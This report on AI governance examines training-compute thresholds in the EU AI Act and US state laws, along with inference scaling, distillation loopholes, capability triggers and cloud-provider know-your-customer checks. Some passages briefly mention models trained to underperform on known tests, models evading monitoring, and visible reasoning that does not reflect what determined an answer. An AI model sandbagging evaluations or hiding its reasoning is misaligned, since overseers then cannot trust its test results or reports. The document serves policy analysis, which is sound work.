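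| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Duties apply since August 2025 | Counted | Counted | Not counted |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Took effect in January 2026 | Counted | Not mentioned | Not counted |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Counted, as in SB 53 | Not mentioned | Not counted |

A developer can stay below all these thresholds by using an API for distillation, which means training a small "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" that may belong to another company. Suppose the student has 30 billion parameters and trains on 10 trillion tokens, of which one trillion come from the 400-billion-parameter model in the example. Training the student takes 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and generating the teacher's answers takes another 8 × 10²³. The total is about a quarter of the EU threshold, because the compute that trained the teacher doesn't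 count.

Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* notes that this might not work in the EU, where regulators can also classify a model by its benchmark results. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature originally passed in June 2025 closed the gap in another way, by covering models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

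### A crude first filter

Heim and Koessler defend the threshold only as a first filter. They argue that it should identify models that deserve a closer look, and that tests of those models' capabilities should then determine which safeguards the developer needs. They want the filter to use a measure that is easy to calculate, available before training and verifiable by cloud companies. The EU uses a comparable filter for online platforms, which must assess their risks to society once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU.

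Training compute is a very crude proxy for risk. More compute tends to reduce loss, lower loss tends to bring greater capabilities, and greater capabilities tend to bring greater risk, but there are exceptions at every step. Risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself.

Hooker thinks the relationship is too unstable to support a fixed threshold. On one public leaderboard, the best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 per cent in two years. She also points out that Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed the older Falcon 180B.

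In this last comparison, the gap is smaller in FLOP than in parameters. Llama 3 8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion. By the training formula, the smaller model used about a fifth as much compute, although it had less than a twentieth as many parameters. It still performed better, which shows that the same amount of compute produces more capability as methods improve. The comparison doesn't show that compute is a poor guide to the differences between models built at the same time with similar methods.

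Hooker's other main objection is that scaling laws are poor at predicting when a model will acquire a particular skill, although they forecast loss fairly well. Researchers also often fit them to fewer than 100 models. She adds that a compute threshold treats two models with the same training compute alike, even if only one has had safety training.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks what thresholds are for. This answers the example of the safely trained model, because crossing the threshold only sends it for evaluation, where the developer can show that it is safe. The reply doesn't work for a dangerous model below the threshold, which the law may never require anyone to evaluate. Their case therefore depends on few dangerous models falling below the threshold. They expected the relationship between compute and risk to change only gradually, and thought that improvements after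 pre-training would rarely let a model match one with many times more pre-training compute.

Pistillo and colleagues take up the same problems as Hooker, though without addressing Hooker by name. They concede that specialised models in biology or chemistry can be dangerous with little compute, and that developers may find creative ways to count compute. But they think the main alternative, testing capabilities, is worse as a first step. Small changes to a prompt can change the results, and no test can easily prove that a model lacks an ability. A developer can also train a model to do badly on a known test. And if the law depends on test results, developers can't be sure before training whether it will apply. The paper recommends using a compute threshold together with capability tests, and giving regulators power to update the threshold quickly.

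Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* states the empirical assumption behind this debate: the leading language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, so dangerous abilities will probably appear in them first.

### Frontier models below 10²⁶

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and a lead author on the 2020 paper behind the training formula, published new evidence on that assumption on 4 December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. He also wrote that public estimates of their training compute had usually been too high.

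*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification that Kaplan's figure already includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, so counting that compute wouldn't bring these models back above the threshold. In the comments, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, did exceed 10²⁶, while several versions of the smaller Opus did not. If so, Anthropic is a frontier developer under SB 53, but some of its strongest products are not frontier models.

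Anthropic seems to have expected to pass the threshold sooner. In an early 2025 message reproduced by Willison (2025), it told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wasn't a 10²⁶ model but that future models would be much bigger.

The disclosure is less damaging to the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP falls outside SB 53 but is at five times the EU threshold. However, Kaplan added that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10²⁶ FLOP, so some may be close to the EU threshold too.

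How long the lower threshold continues to cover such models depends on how fast improvements in algorithmic efficiency reduce the compute needed for a given capability. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) estimate that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today will need 10²⁵ in about 15 months. Older research cited by Pistillo and colleagues found that efficiency doubled every nine months, at which rate the same reduction would take two and a half years.

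In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many new methods help large training runs more than small ones. In an example with invented numbers, a mixture-of-experts design improves efficiency by 10 per cent at 10²⁰ FLOP but fourfold at 10²⁵ FLOP. The average yearly efficiency gain measured on frontier models may therefore overstate how quickly smaller runs catch up.

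Reinforcement learning has also weakened the link between pre-training and capability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports some of Kaplan's figures, in which Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pre-training loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pre-training loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. Anthropic obtained these scores with different test settings, so small gaps may mean little, but the gap between GPT-4.5 and o3 is larger than the gain from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet.

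The broader trend fits these cases. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on Epoch's own index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and more reinforcement learning.

On this evidence, Hooker was right that a fixed number would soon miss important models, and 10²⁶ is now too high to be the only test of whether a frontier AI law applies. Compute still matters, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But companies also use it for experiments and test runs, which the usual definition of training compute excludes.

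### Changing the number

Lawmakers could lower the threshold as training methods improve. Heim and Koessler explain that they would have to do so to keep catching the same level of capability, but that this would bring in more and more small developers. A threshold that started at 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024 and fell sixfold every year would reach 7.7 × 10²² FLOP in 2028, about the amount used to train the 3.8-billion-parameter model in the Commission's guidelines.

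The regulator can lower the threshold more slowly than that, or even raise it, if society learns to defend itself against a given capability or if tests show that models at a certain level are harmless.

The rules differ in who can change the threshold. Executive Order 14110 left updates to the Secretary of Commerce, and the AI Act lets the Commission amend its threshold by delegated act, which doesn't require a new law. In California, the Department of Technology reviews SB 53's definitions every year and can recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them.

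Automatic adjustment would avoid some of the delay. SB 1047 would have covered training runs that both cost more than $100 million and exceeded 10²⁶ operations. At the prices Heim and Koessler used, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, and they cite research showing that compute per dollar doubles roughly every two years. The cost test would therefore have raised the effective threshold over time, as Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* points out. This would have protected start-ups but also exempted increasingly capable models.

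Hooker prefers a relative threshold, under which regulators would rank each year's models on several measures, possibly including compute, and examine the top 5 to 10 per cent. Heim and Koessler describe a simpler version, set at the compute of the largest model or a tenth of it. For either version, regulators would need confidential reports from developers, at least on compute. If public estimates are usually too high, as Kaplan says they were for Claude, a regulator who relied on them would set the threshold too high.

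### Capability triggers and developer-level triggers

A capability trigger would attach duties to what a model can do. The AI Act already has one alongside its compute threshold, covering any model whose capabilities match those of the most advanced models. This is the most direct way to cover capable models that stay under a compute threshold through distillation or efficient training, but somebody has to test the model first. A regulator may not know that a model exists until its developer releases it, and by then the developer may have used it internally for months.

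OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed an intermediate measure, under which companies would commit to common limits based partly on pre-training loss and would not pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss reflects better methods as well as more compute, so efficiency gains would not erode this limit as they do a compute threshold. But Kaplan objects that pre-training loss misses reinforcement learning, and that a limit on loss alone could push companies to do more reinforcement learning. Companies also measure loss on different data. Kaplan would instead combine tests of finished models with measures of how well they can evade monitoring and how much AI contributes to building its successors, and let independent evaluators see inside the companies.

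*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute and capability thresholds have separate functions and can't replace each other. That still seems right as far as timing goes, because a regulator can know a model's compute before training but its capabilities only afterwards. This is a reason for the law to cover a model that meets either threshold, as the EU's does.

A developer-level trigger would attach duties to the company and cover all its advanced models. SB 53 has a revenue test, but it only narrows the law. A company with $10 billion in revenue has no duties under it unless it has trained a model above 10²⁶ operations. If meeting either the revenue test or the compute test were enough, Anthropic's smaller models would be covered along with its largest. But revenue is a poor measure of technical strength, and a revenue test would miss a well-funded start-up that has nothing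 to sell yet.

A company's total compute would be a better measure than the compute used in a single training run, because splitting one run into several would not reduce the total. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log all its computing work in chip-hours and publish how much goes to improving capabilities. In their illustration, that share falls from 66 to 20 per cent when a company slows its research, and serving customers takes 51 per cent. They designed the scheme to verify a slowdown, but the same log could show which companies do enough research to need supervision.

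The log's usefulness depends on its categories. Dean and Larsen think their basic version would be too easy to cheat, but that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6 per cent. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than let companies relabel capabilities research as something else. Anthropic has started publishing figures of this kind voluntarily in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

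Dean and Larsen's log has a separate category for outside customers' inference, so a regulator could see how much compute a company devotes to those customers, but not who they are or what they ask for. A company-level trigger would also miss a small firm that distils a dangerous model from answers it bought through an API, since neither its revenue nor its compute would be unusually large.

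## Counting the compute a model uses when it runs

Training-compute thresholds cover only the compute used to train a model, but people can get better answers from the finished model by using more compute on each task. This practice, called inference scaling, might let a model below a legal threshold match one above it. An API customer may choose how much compute to use months after the developer worked out whether the law applied.

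### How more inference improves an answer

The simplest way to use more compute when running a model is to let it reason for longer. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which helps it break a problem into parts, notice mistakes and change its approach. By the inference formula, generating 10,000 tokens of reasoning takes about ten times as much compute as generating 1,000. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's charts showing that o1's score on a difficult mathematics test rose both with more reinforcement learning and with more inference.

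A user can also ask the same question many times and keep the best answer. Suppose a model solves a problem on 1 per cent of attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent, and with 500 attempts it is over 99 per cent. But the user needs a way to recognise the right answer. A programmer can run tests on each attempt, and a mathematician can use a proof checker, but there is no quick way to find the best of 500 business plans. Repeated sampling therefore helps most in mathematics and coding.

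An agent can use far more compute than a model giving a single answer, because it runs a model in a loop, gives it tools and feeds the results back to it. *The Inference Gap*, a paper by Caparelli Piochi for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, describes a hypothetical cybersecurity agent whose model seems safe when testers look at single answers. With tools for running code and searching the web, the agent looks for weak points in a system, tries attacks, reads about newly disclosed vulnerabilities and tries again. One task can take hundreds of calls to the model, and an agent can divide the work among several subagents.

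A provider can limit the length of a single answer, but it has less control over repeated sampling and agents, because customers can build both from ordinary API calls.

### Gains and plateaus

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared public results on four tests: graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond), competition mathematics, expert questions from many fields, and reasoning about long documents. It grouped the results by the model's training compute and the number of tokens the model generated, then averaged the ten best scores in each group.

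Models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP reached 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond with 111,300 tokens, while models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but the token counts differ by a factor of 14, which is about 1.2 orders.

Scores levelled off on every test once models had generated enough tokens, and models with more training compute did better at any given number of tokens. Reasoning for longer could make up for some of the gap in training compute, but not all of it. Scores levelled off in every half-year of releases that Ruiloba Portilla examined, but the number of tokens at which they peaked generally rose, so a number measured on one year's models may be too low for the next year's.

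OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, open-weight models released on the same day, allow a closer comparison. The larger model took nine times as much compute to train and scored higher on every test at every reasoning setting. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the same proportional increase in tokens raised the larger model's score by five times as many points as the smaller model's. On tau2-bench, which tests how well agents use tools, the smaller model gained more. Each gain was calculated from only two reasoning settings, so the exact ratios are unreliable, but the results suggest that the value of extra inference depends heavily on the task.

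The data is also limited because developers rarely disclose training compute, so most figures for closed models are estimates. The tests lean towards science and mathematics, and the analysis leaves out repeated sampling, which may be the easiest method for an outsider to use.

### Exchange rates between inference and training

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) proposes rates for converting extra inference compute into training compute. Its baseline is a "compute-optimal" model, whose size and amount of training data give the best performance for the compute used in training. As such models get larger, their parameters and training tokens increase in proportion. Training compute depends on the product of the two, so it grows with the square of the model's size, while the compute needed to generate each token grows only in proportion to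 size. A compute-optimal model trained with 100 times as much compute therefore needs about ten times as much compute per generated token.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute than the baseline usually reduces the training compute needed by a factor of about 100. Beyond that, more inference compute usually stops improving performance, except in mathematics and coding, where using 100,000 to 1 million times more reduces the training compute needed by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

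Both rates come from a review that Villalobos and David Atkinson wrote for Epoch AI in 2023, before reasoning models existed. Pistillo and Villalobos illustrate them with later results on repeated sampling and older results from AlphaCode, a system for competitive programming. On one mathematics test, taking ten times as many samples helped as much as using five times as much training compute. At that rate, 3 orders of magnitude more inference compute would save 2.1 orders of magnitude of training compute, and 5 to 6 would save 3.5 to 4.2, close to the published rates. On a coding test, using 1,000 times as much inference compute helped slightly more than using 100 times as much training compute.

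Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that these experiments were not designed to measure an exchange rate between training and inference compute. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes the 2023 review's warning that techniques and subjects vary too much for precise general figures. The review's rule of thumb was that each technique saves about one order of magnitude, so saving two probably requires combining techniques.

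| Estimate | Extra inference | Equivalent increase in training compute | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pistillo and Villalobos, most tasks | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times | The 2023 review |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, mathematics and coding | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times | The 2023 review, with examples from repeated sampling |
| Ord | 10 times | 3 to 10 times | The 2023 review |
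| Ruiloba Portilla | 14 times as many tokens | 10 times | Public results on GPQA Diamond |

Ruiloba Portilla's result supports the general rate for the first order of magnitude. It may understate the value of inference, because it counts tokens and smaller models use less compute per token. If both groups of models were compute-optimal, the smaller ones would have about a third as many parameters, so 14 times the tokens would take less than five times the FLOP. The result doesn't test the second order of magnitude or the much larger savings in mathematics and coding.

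In Ord's more alarming example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP uses 10,000 times more inference compute to perform like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. That trades 4 orders of magnitude of inference compute for 3 of training compute, a better rate than Pistillo and Villalobos found even for mathematics and coding. Ruiloba Portilla thinks the plateaus make such a jump less likely. That seems right for most tasks, but nobody has shown that the jump is impossible on tasks where a computer can check the answers.

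### Using a smaller model to avoid a threshold

Suppose a developer wants the performance of a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, the American threshold. Instead of training one, the developer trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, and gives it 1,000 times the inference. Compute-optimal training uses about 20 tokens per parameter, so the training formula gives the size of the smaller model:

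6 × parameters × (20 × parameters) = 10²⁴, so parameters ≈ 9.1 × 10¹⁰

The smaller model has about 91 billion parameters and the larger one ten times as many. If an ordinary answer is 1,000 tokens long, the totals in FLOP are:

| | Smaller model with 1,000 times the inference | Larger model answering once |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 10²⁴ | 10²⁶ |
| Each question | 1.8 × 10¹⁷ | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ |
| Total after 1 million questions | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
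| Total after 1 billion questions | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |

Each question costs 100 times as much with the smaller model, because it generates 1,000 times as many tokens at a tenth of the cost per token. The two totals are equal when the extra cost of the questions has used up the saving in training:

(10²⁶ − 10²⁴) ÷ (1.83 × 10¹⁷ − 1.83 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 550 million questions

At the prices Heim and Koessler used, the smaller model costs about $700,000 to train and 13 cents per question, while the larger one costs $70 million to train and about a tenth of a cent per question.

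The calculation assumes that 1,000 times the inference makes up for 100 times less training on the task in question. It also assumes that both models are compute-optimal and use all their parameters for every token, and it ignores the extra compute needed to handle a long context. The break-even point would rise to about 6 billion questions if 100 times the inference were enough, and fall to 55 million if ordinary answers were 10,000 tokens long.

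In practice, developers also usually train smaller models on more data than is compute-optimal. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the typical model size relative to the optimum has been falling by about 40 per cent a year. A smaller model takes less compute to run, which raises the break-even point further.

Avoiding the threshold in this way would soon cost a company with a popular chatbot more than it saved. Pistillo and Villalobos give this as a reason the loophole may matter less than expected. But someone who needs only 10,000 answers would spend about $1,300 on inference, far less than the cost of training even the smaller model. A customer who uses the smaller model through an API also avoids the training cost.

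Ord makes a similar point about stolen weights. They are worth less to a thief who wants to run a large business, because most of the cost is now in inference. They may be worth more to someone who wants a few very good answers about chemical or biological weapons, since more models can give such answers with enough compute.

Limits on chips have the same uneven effect. The withdrawn AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed most countries about 50,000 H100s each. At half their peak speed, those chips could answer about 13,500 questions a second with the larger model, but only about 135 with the smaller one. The lower rate is too slow for a popular chatbot, but at over 11 million questions a day it would be plenty for a weapons programme.

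### The falling cost of a given capability

The extra cost of each question may not last long. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a 100-fold cost disadvantage would disappear in less than two years.

The estimate tracks the lowest price of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could reach the same score for $0.0004 per question. The price fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold a year for games. It fell fastest, 75-fold a year, soon after a model first reached a given score. Two years later, the decline had slowed to 4.7-fold a year.

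Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study of what it costs to run language models, cites research in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test but only 3.2-fold on another. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the cost of running a broad set of tests fell by a median of 73-fold a year.

All these figures are prices, which can fall faster than the compute used to run the models. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company may briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up.

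One of Ord's more hopeful arguments is that the first AI systems to match human workers may need so much inference that they cost more than the workers. Policymakers and safety researchers could then study them before they changed the economy. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues, however, that these high costs may be temporary, because the cost of reaching a given capability falls so quickly. If prices keep falling at close to recent rates, governments would have perhaps a year or two to prepare.

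### Inference for users and inference for training

Ord distinguishes between inference at deployment, which improves the answer a user receives, and inference during training, in which a developer uses a model's best answers to train another model.

More inference at deployment means the same chips can serve fewer users. It also makes access less equal, because people who pay more get better answers. By late 2025, OpenAI was charging ten times as much for access to the versions of its models that used the most inference. A provider can spread this work across many smaller data centres, so Ord expects customer checks, data-centre monitoring and chip export controls to become less effective at controlling who gets advanced AI. An earlier version of the report, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, predicted that rapid growth in inference at deployment would "derail" governance by training-compute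 thresholds. The later version describes the thresholds only as potentially undermined.

Inference during training would have different effects. A developer can have a reasoning model produce many proofs or programs, keep the ones that pass a check, and train the next model on them. Ord cites reports that OpenAI may have trained o3 partly on answers from o1, and that xAI used about as much compute for Grok 4's reinforcement learning as for its pre-training.

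AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, shows how much this process can improve a model. In each round, the program played 25,000 games against itself, searching through thousands of positions to choose better moves than its network would have picked alone. DeepMind then trained the network to choose those moves without the search, and used the improved network in the next round. Within three days, the program beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, winning 100 games to 0. The best human players are rated in the low 3,000s. After 40 days, the program was rated 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it, so the search added more than 2,000 points without any change to the weights.

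Ord calls this iterated distillation and amplification, and is unsure whether it would work for language models. Most of their tasks have no clear winner, and in October 2025 Ord knew of no company that had succeeded. Ten months later, Ruiloba Portilla found only circumstantial evidence. Inference had become cheap enough to produce large amounts of training data, but outsiders could not see whether companies were using it this way.

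The AI Act's threshold counts inference during training, so a developer can't use that inference to stay below the limit. Ord worries about timing, because the Act requires oversight only when a company places the model on the EU market. Before then, a company could improve its best model many times without outsiders knowing. Ord suggests requiring companies to disclose what their current systems can do and how they plan to improve them.

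### Where the compute goes

Companies publish little about how they divide their compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half its compute for research and development in 2025, down from a larger share in 2024, and the rest to serve its products. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it to serve customers.

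Figures for Anthropic and OpenAI are hard to compare because cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft also offer the two companies' models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that Anthropic pays for the compute behind those services, while OpenAI did not before 2026. The same kind of use can therefore count toward one company's total but not the other's.

Research and development also involves a lot of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model must generate many attempts, and companies also use their own models to do research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven research took about 12 per cent of Anthropic's research and development compute in one week of July 2026. The share of compute that serves customers therefore understates the total share used for inference.

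Industry-wide estimates differ on whether inference has already overtaken training. The consultancy Futurum (2026) calculates that spending on inference infrastructure overtook spending on training in 2025. McKinsey's *The future AI workload* forecasts that inference will become the larger user of AI data centres only by 2030. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a report that inference already used four times as much compute as training. No single percentage is reliable enough to write into a rule, because some of these sources measure spending, others measure electricity or computation, and the early-2020s figures from Google and Amazon covered their own operations.

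Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A limit set in TPP, which measures only arithmetic speed, would miss much of the growth in inference capacity.

### Three gaps in the rules

Caparelli Piochi identifies three gaps in rules that focus on training. "Threshold decoupling" means a model below a compute threshold can match frontier models by using more inference. "Evaluation staleness" means safety tests become outdated when a provider lets the model use more inference than the testers did. "Reasoning opacity" means auditors may be unable to see the model's reasoning or to trust what they see.

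DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, shows that a model trained with less compute than the EU threshold can reach the frontier. It took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, roughly a third of the threshold, and matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. But both models reason at length, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of R1's success came from extra inference and how much from better training.

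There is more direct evidence that evaluations can become outdated. Caparelli Piochi cites research in which models using extended reasoning outperformed models 14 times their size at standard settings. A test that allows only short answers could therefore seriously underestimate a model that customers will use with long ones.

Even if regulators solved the other problems, they could learn from a log that a model generated 50,000 tokens but not why it reached its conclusion. Some companies hide their models' reasoning from outsiders, and experiments have found that visible reasoning doesn't always reflect what determined the answer.

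According to Caparelli Piochi, agents widen all three gaps, and their total inference can far exceed the model's training compute. Inference exceeds training compute only across a very large number of tasks. If an agent calls the 91-billion-parameter model 500 times and generates 20,000 tokens each time, the task takes 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and about 550,000 such tasks would equal the model's training compute. A regulator who watched only for very large totals would therefore miss a single dangerous task.

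### Counting inference towards the threshold

Lawmakers could try to close the first gap by adding inference compute to the training count. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* argues that any measure of performance should include inference as well as training, since a developer can substitute one for the other. But the total inference a model performs for its users would mainly measure how much they use it, and a chatbot doesn't become more capable by answering a billion simple questions.

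Pistillo and Villalobos would instead look at the compute used for each request. If a model uses more than the compute-optimal amount, the regulator converts the excess into training compute at their exchange rate. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that uses 1,000 times the baseline would count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model and cross the EU threshold. (Their own example raises inference from 10¹¹ to 10¹⁵ FLOP and calls this three orders of magnitude, although it is four.)

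The rule would need a clearer baseline. Pistillo and Villalobos put the compute-optimal amount for this model at about 10¹¹ FLOP per request, but a model with 91 billion parameters uses 1.8 × 10¹¹ FLOP for a single token. Taken literally, the rule would put any 1,000-token answer about three orders of magnitude above the baseline, and even a short, ordinary reply could push the model over the threshold. Lawmakers would have to define a standard answer length, which would differ between a chatbot and a coding agent.

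The exchange rate between training compute and the compute used to run a model would also be a problem, because it varies by task and stops applying when performance levels off. Whether a model was above the threshold could depend on the customer who used the most compute to run it. Developers could also no longer estimate before training whether the law would apply.

A simpler approach, which avoids measuring individual requests, is to assume that people will use heavy inference and lower the threshold in advance. Ord describes a rule that would cover all models above 10²⁶ FLOP of pre-training, and models above a lower level, such as 10²⁴, if their developers had trained them to use large amounts of inference. But training models to reason is now so common that the lower threshold would probably apply to most new models.

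Lowering the threshold by one order of magnitude might be manageable. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 20 organisations with models above 10²⁵ FLOP and fewer than 40 with models above 10²⁴. Covering the larger savings possible in mathematics and coding would require a threshold of 10²³ or 10²² FLOP, where there were already hundreds of models. A modest reduction seems reasonable as a safety margin, but the evidence is too weak for an exact conversion.

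### Testing at the largest deployed budget

The other remedy is to test what a model can do with as much inference as its users will have. Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget available in a single call and test for dangerous capabilities at that budget. Developers would also keep logs of the model's reasoning in high-risk uses and let auditors see them on request. The code of practice that accompanies the AI Act already requires developers to account for inference compute, according to Ord, so the EU could add these requirements as technical annexes.

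Testing measures capability directly, so it needs no exchange rate between training and inference compute. It also takes relatively little compute, at least for short questions. Giving the larger model in the earlier example 1,000 questions, with 1,000 times the usual inference compute for each, would take 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about 0.002 per cent of its training compute. Tests of agents take more compute, because one task can involve hundreds of calls, and more work, because people may have to set up the tools and judge the results.

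The declared budget is the weak point. A limit of 50,000 tokens per call doesn't stop a customer from making 1,000 calls and choosing the best result. A developer also can't foresee every tool that customers will connect to a model, or every way they will organise a team of agents. For an open-weight model, the developer doesn't control the budget at all, and Caparelli Piochi would require only a disclosure in the model's documentation.

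Testing a model at several compute budgets would help with this. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, customers could probably raise it further by using more compute, so the developer should leave a wider margin of safety. If the score has levelled off, more of the same kind of reasoning is unlikely to help, although a new tool still might. The tests should include repeated sampling and common tools, since customers can easily add them.

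Developers would also have to repeat the tests when they raise the limits or when customers find better ways to use the model. A provider can watch for unusually heavy use of its API and retest the model at that level. A customer who spread 1,000 attempts at one problem across many accounts would be harder to notice, because each account would look like an ordinary user's.

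## Making cloud providers check customers and workloads

AI developers often rent their chips from cloud providers, which already know who is paying, which machines each customer has, and for how long. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim and colleagues propose using this knowledge to enforce rules on AI, much as governments rely on banks to detect money laundering. The proposal would apply only to customers who use enough compute to train or deploy frontier models, which excludes most cloud customers.

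### Securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer

As a securer, a compute provider protects models against theft and sabotage. It guards the buildings, updates firmware, keeps customers' workloads apart and runs the firewalls. The customer remains responsible for its own staff, passwords and data. Heim and colleagues think these precautions stop most opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not state-backed hacking groups. They suggest stricter legal standards for companies that host frontier models, like those for data centres that handle medical or defence data.

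As a record keeper, the provider stores information about its customers and how they use its machines. It already collects most of this information for billing and maintenance. A government could use the records to see where compute is going and to link an account to a real organisation. After an accident, the records could help investigators work out who had trained or run the model. Often the provider would keep the records itself and hand them over only when the law required it.

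A cloud provider acting as a verifier has to analyse its records as well as keep them. For example, a developer might declare that it is training several small models, which are exempt from reporting, when it is really training one large model that it must report. The provider would compare the declaration with the developer's actual use and refer the mismatch to the regulator. It could monitor risky customers continuously and spot-check the rest.

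A provider acts as an enforcer when it withholds compute. It might refuse to start a large training run until the developer proves that it has notified the government, or slow a suspicious job while the regulator investigates. The provider can easily close an account because it controls the machines, but to block one particular model it would currently have to look at the customer's code or data, since it has no other way to tell which model is running.

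These roles work less well when the compute provider and the developer are the same company, as at Google, or have close financial ties, as OpenAI and Microsoft did when Heim and colleagues wrote. Both sides then profit from fast AI development and have a reason to hide violations. The report suggests whistleblower protection, direct inspections and perhaps licences for compute providers.

### Checking who the customer is

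Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, had already described the identity checks in more detail. They borrowed the idea from banking, where know-your-customer (KYC) rules require banks to verify who their clients are. Their scheme would apply above a threshold of total compute, which they first put at roughly the amount used to train GPT-4. Two months later, Heim and Egan supported the higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations in Executive Order 14110. A provider would proceed roughly as follows:

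1. Collect the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and list of directors.
2. Identify the "beneficial owners", the people who exercise substantial control over the company or own at least 25 per cent of it.
3. Check these details against government registries.
4. Ask what the customer wants the compute for, and whether it will rent any of it to others.
5. Look for warning signs defined by the government, such as unclear funding, strong links to a country of concern, or a request for far more compute than the best current models need.
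6. Report high-risk customers, refuse those the law bars, and watch for later changes in use.

Because customers may buy more computing time as they go, the provider would set alerts at, for example, 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access. Egan and Heim expect few borderline cases, because most customers use either a small fraction of what a frontier developer needs or clearly more than the threshold.

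The scheme relies on the provider's ability to meter its chips and switch them off, which Heim and Egan see as the advantage of rented chips over shipped ones. A customer also can't stockpile rented computing time, whereas a buyer can accumulate chips and combine them into a large cluster.

For rentals below the threshold, Heim and Egan propose that the US government collect figures every six months on how much compute each region rents. A sharp rise in China could mean that developers there are splitting up large jobs, or renting machines for small jobs to free their own chips for training.

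Banking also shows that such rules need enforcement. Few American banks complied with the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, when regulators did little to enforce them. After a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, banks filed many more reports, and their customers tried harder to avoid being reported. By 2022, American financial institutions were spending an estimated $40.7 billion a year on compliance with financial-crime rules. Egan and Heim expect much lower costs for compute because the scheme would cover only a few customers of a few large companies.

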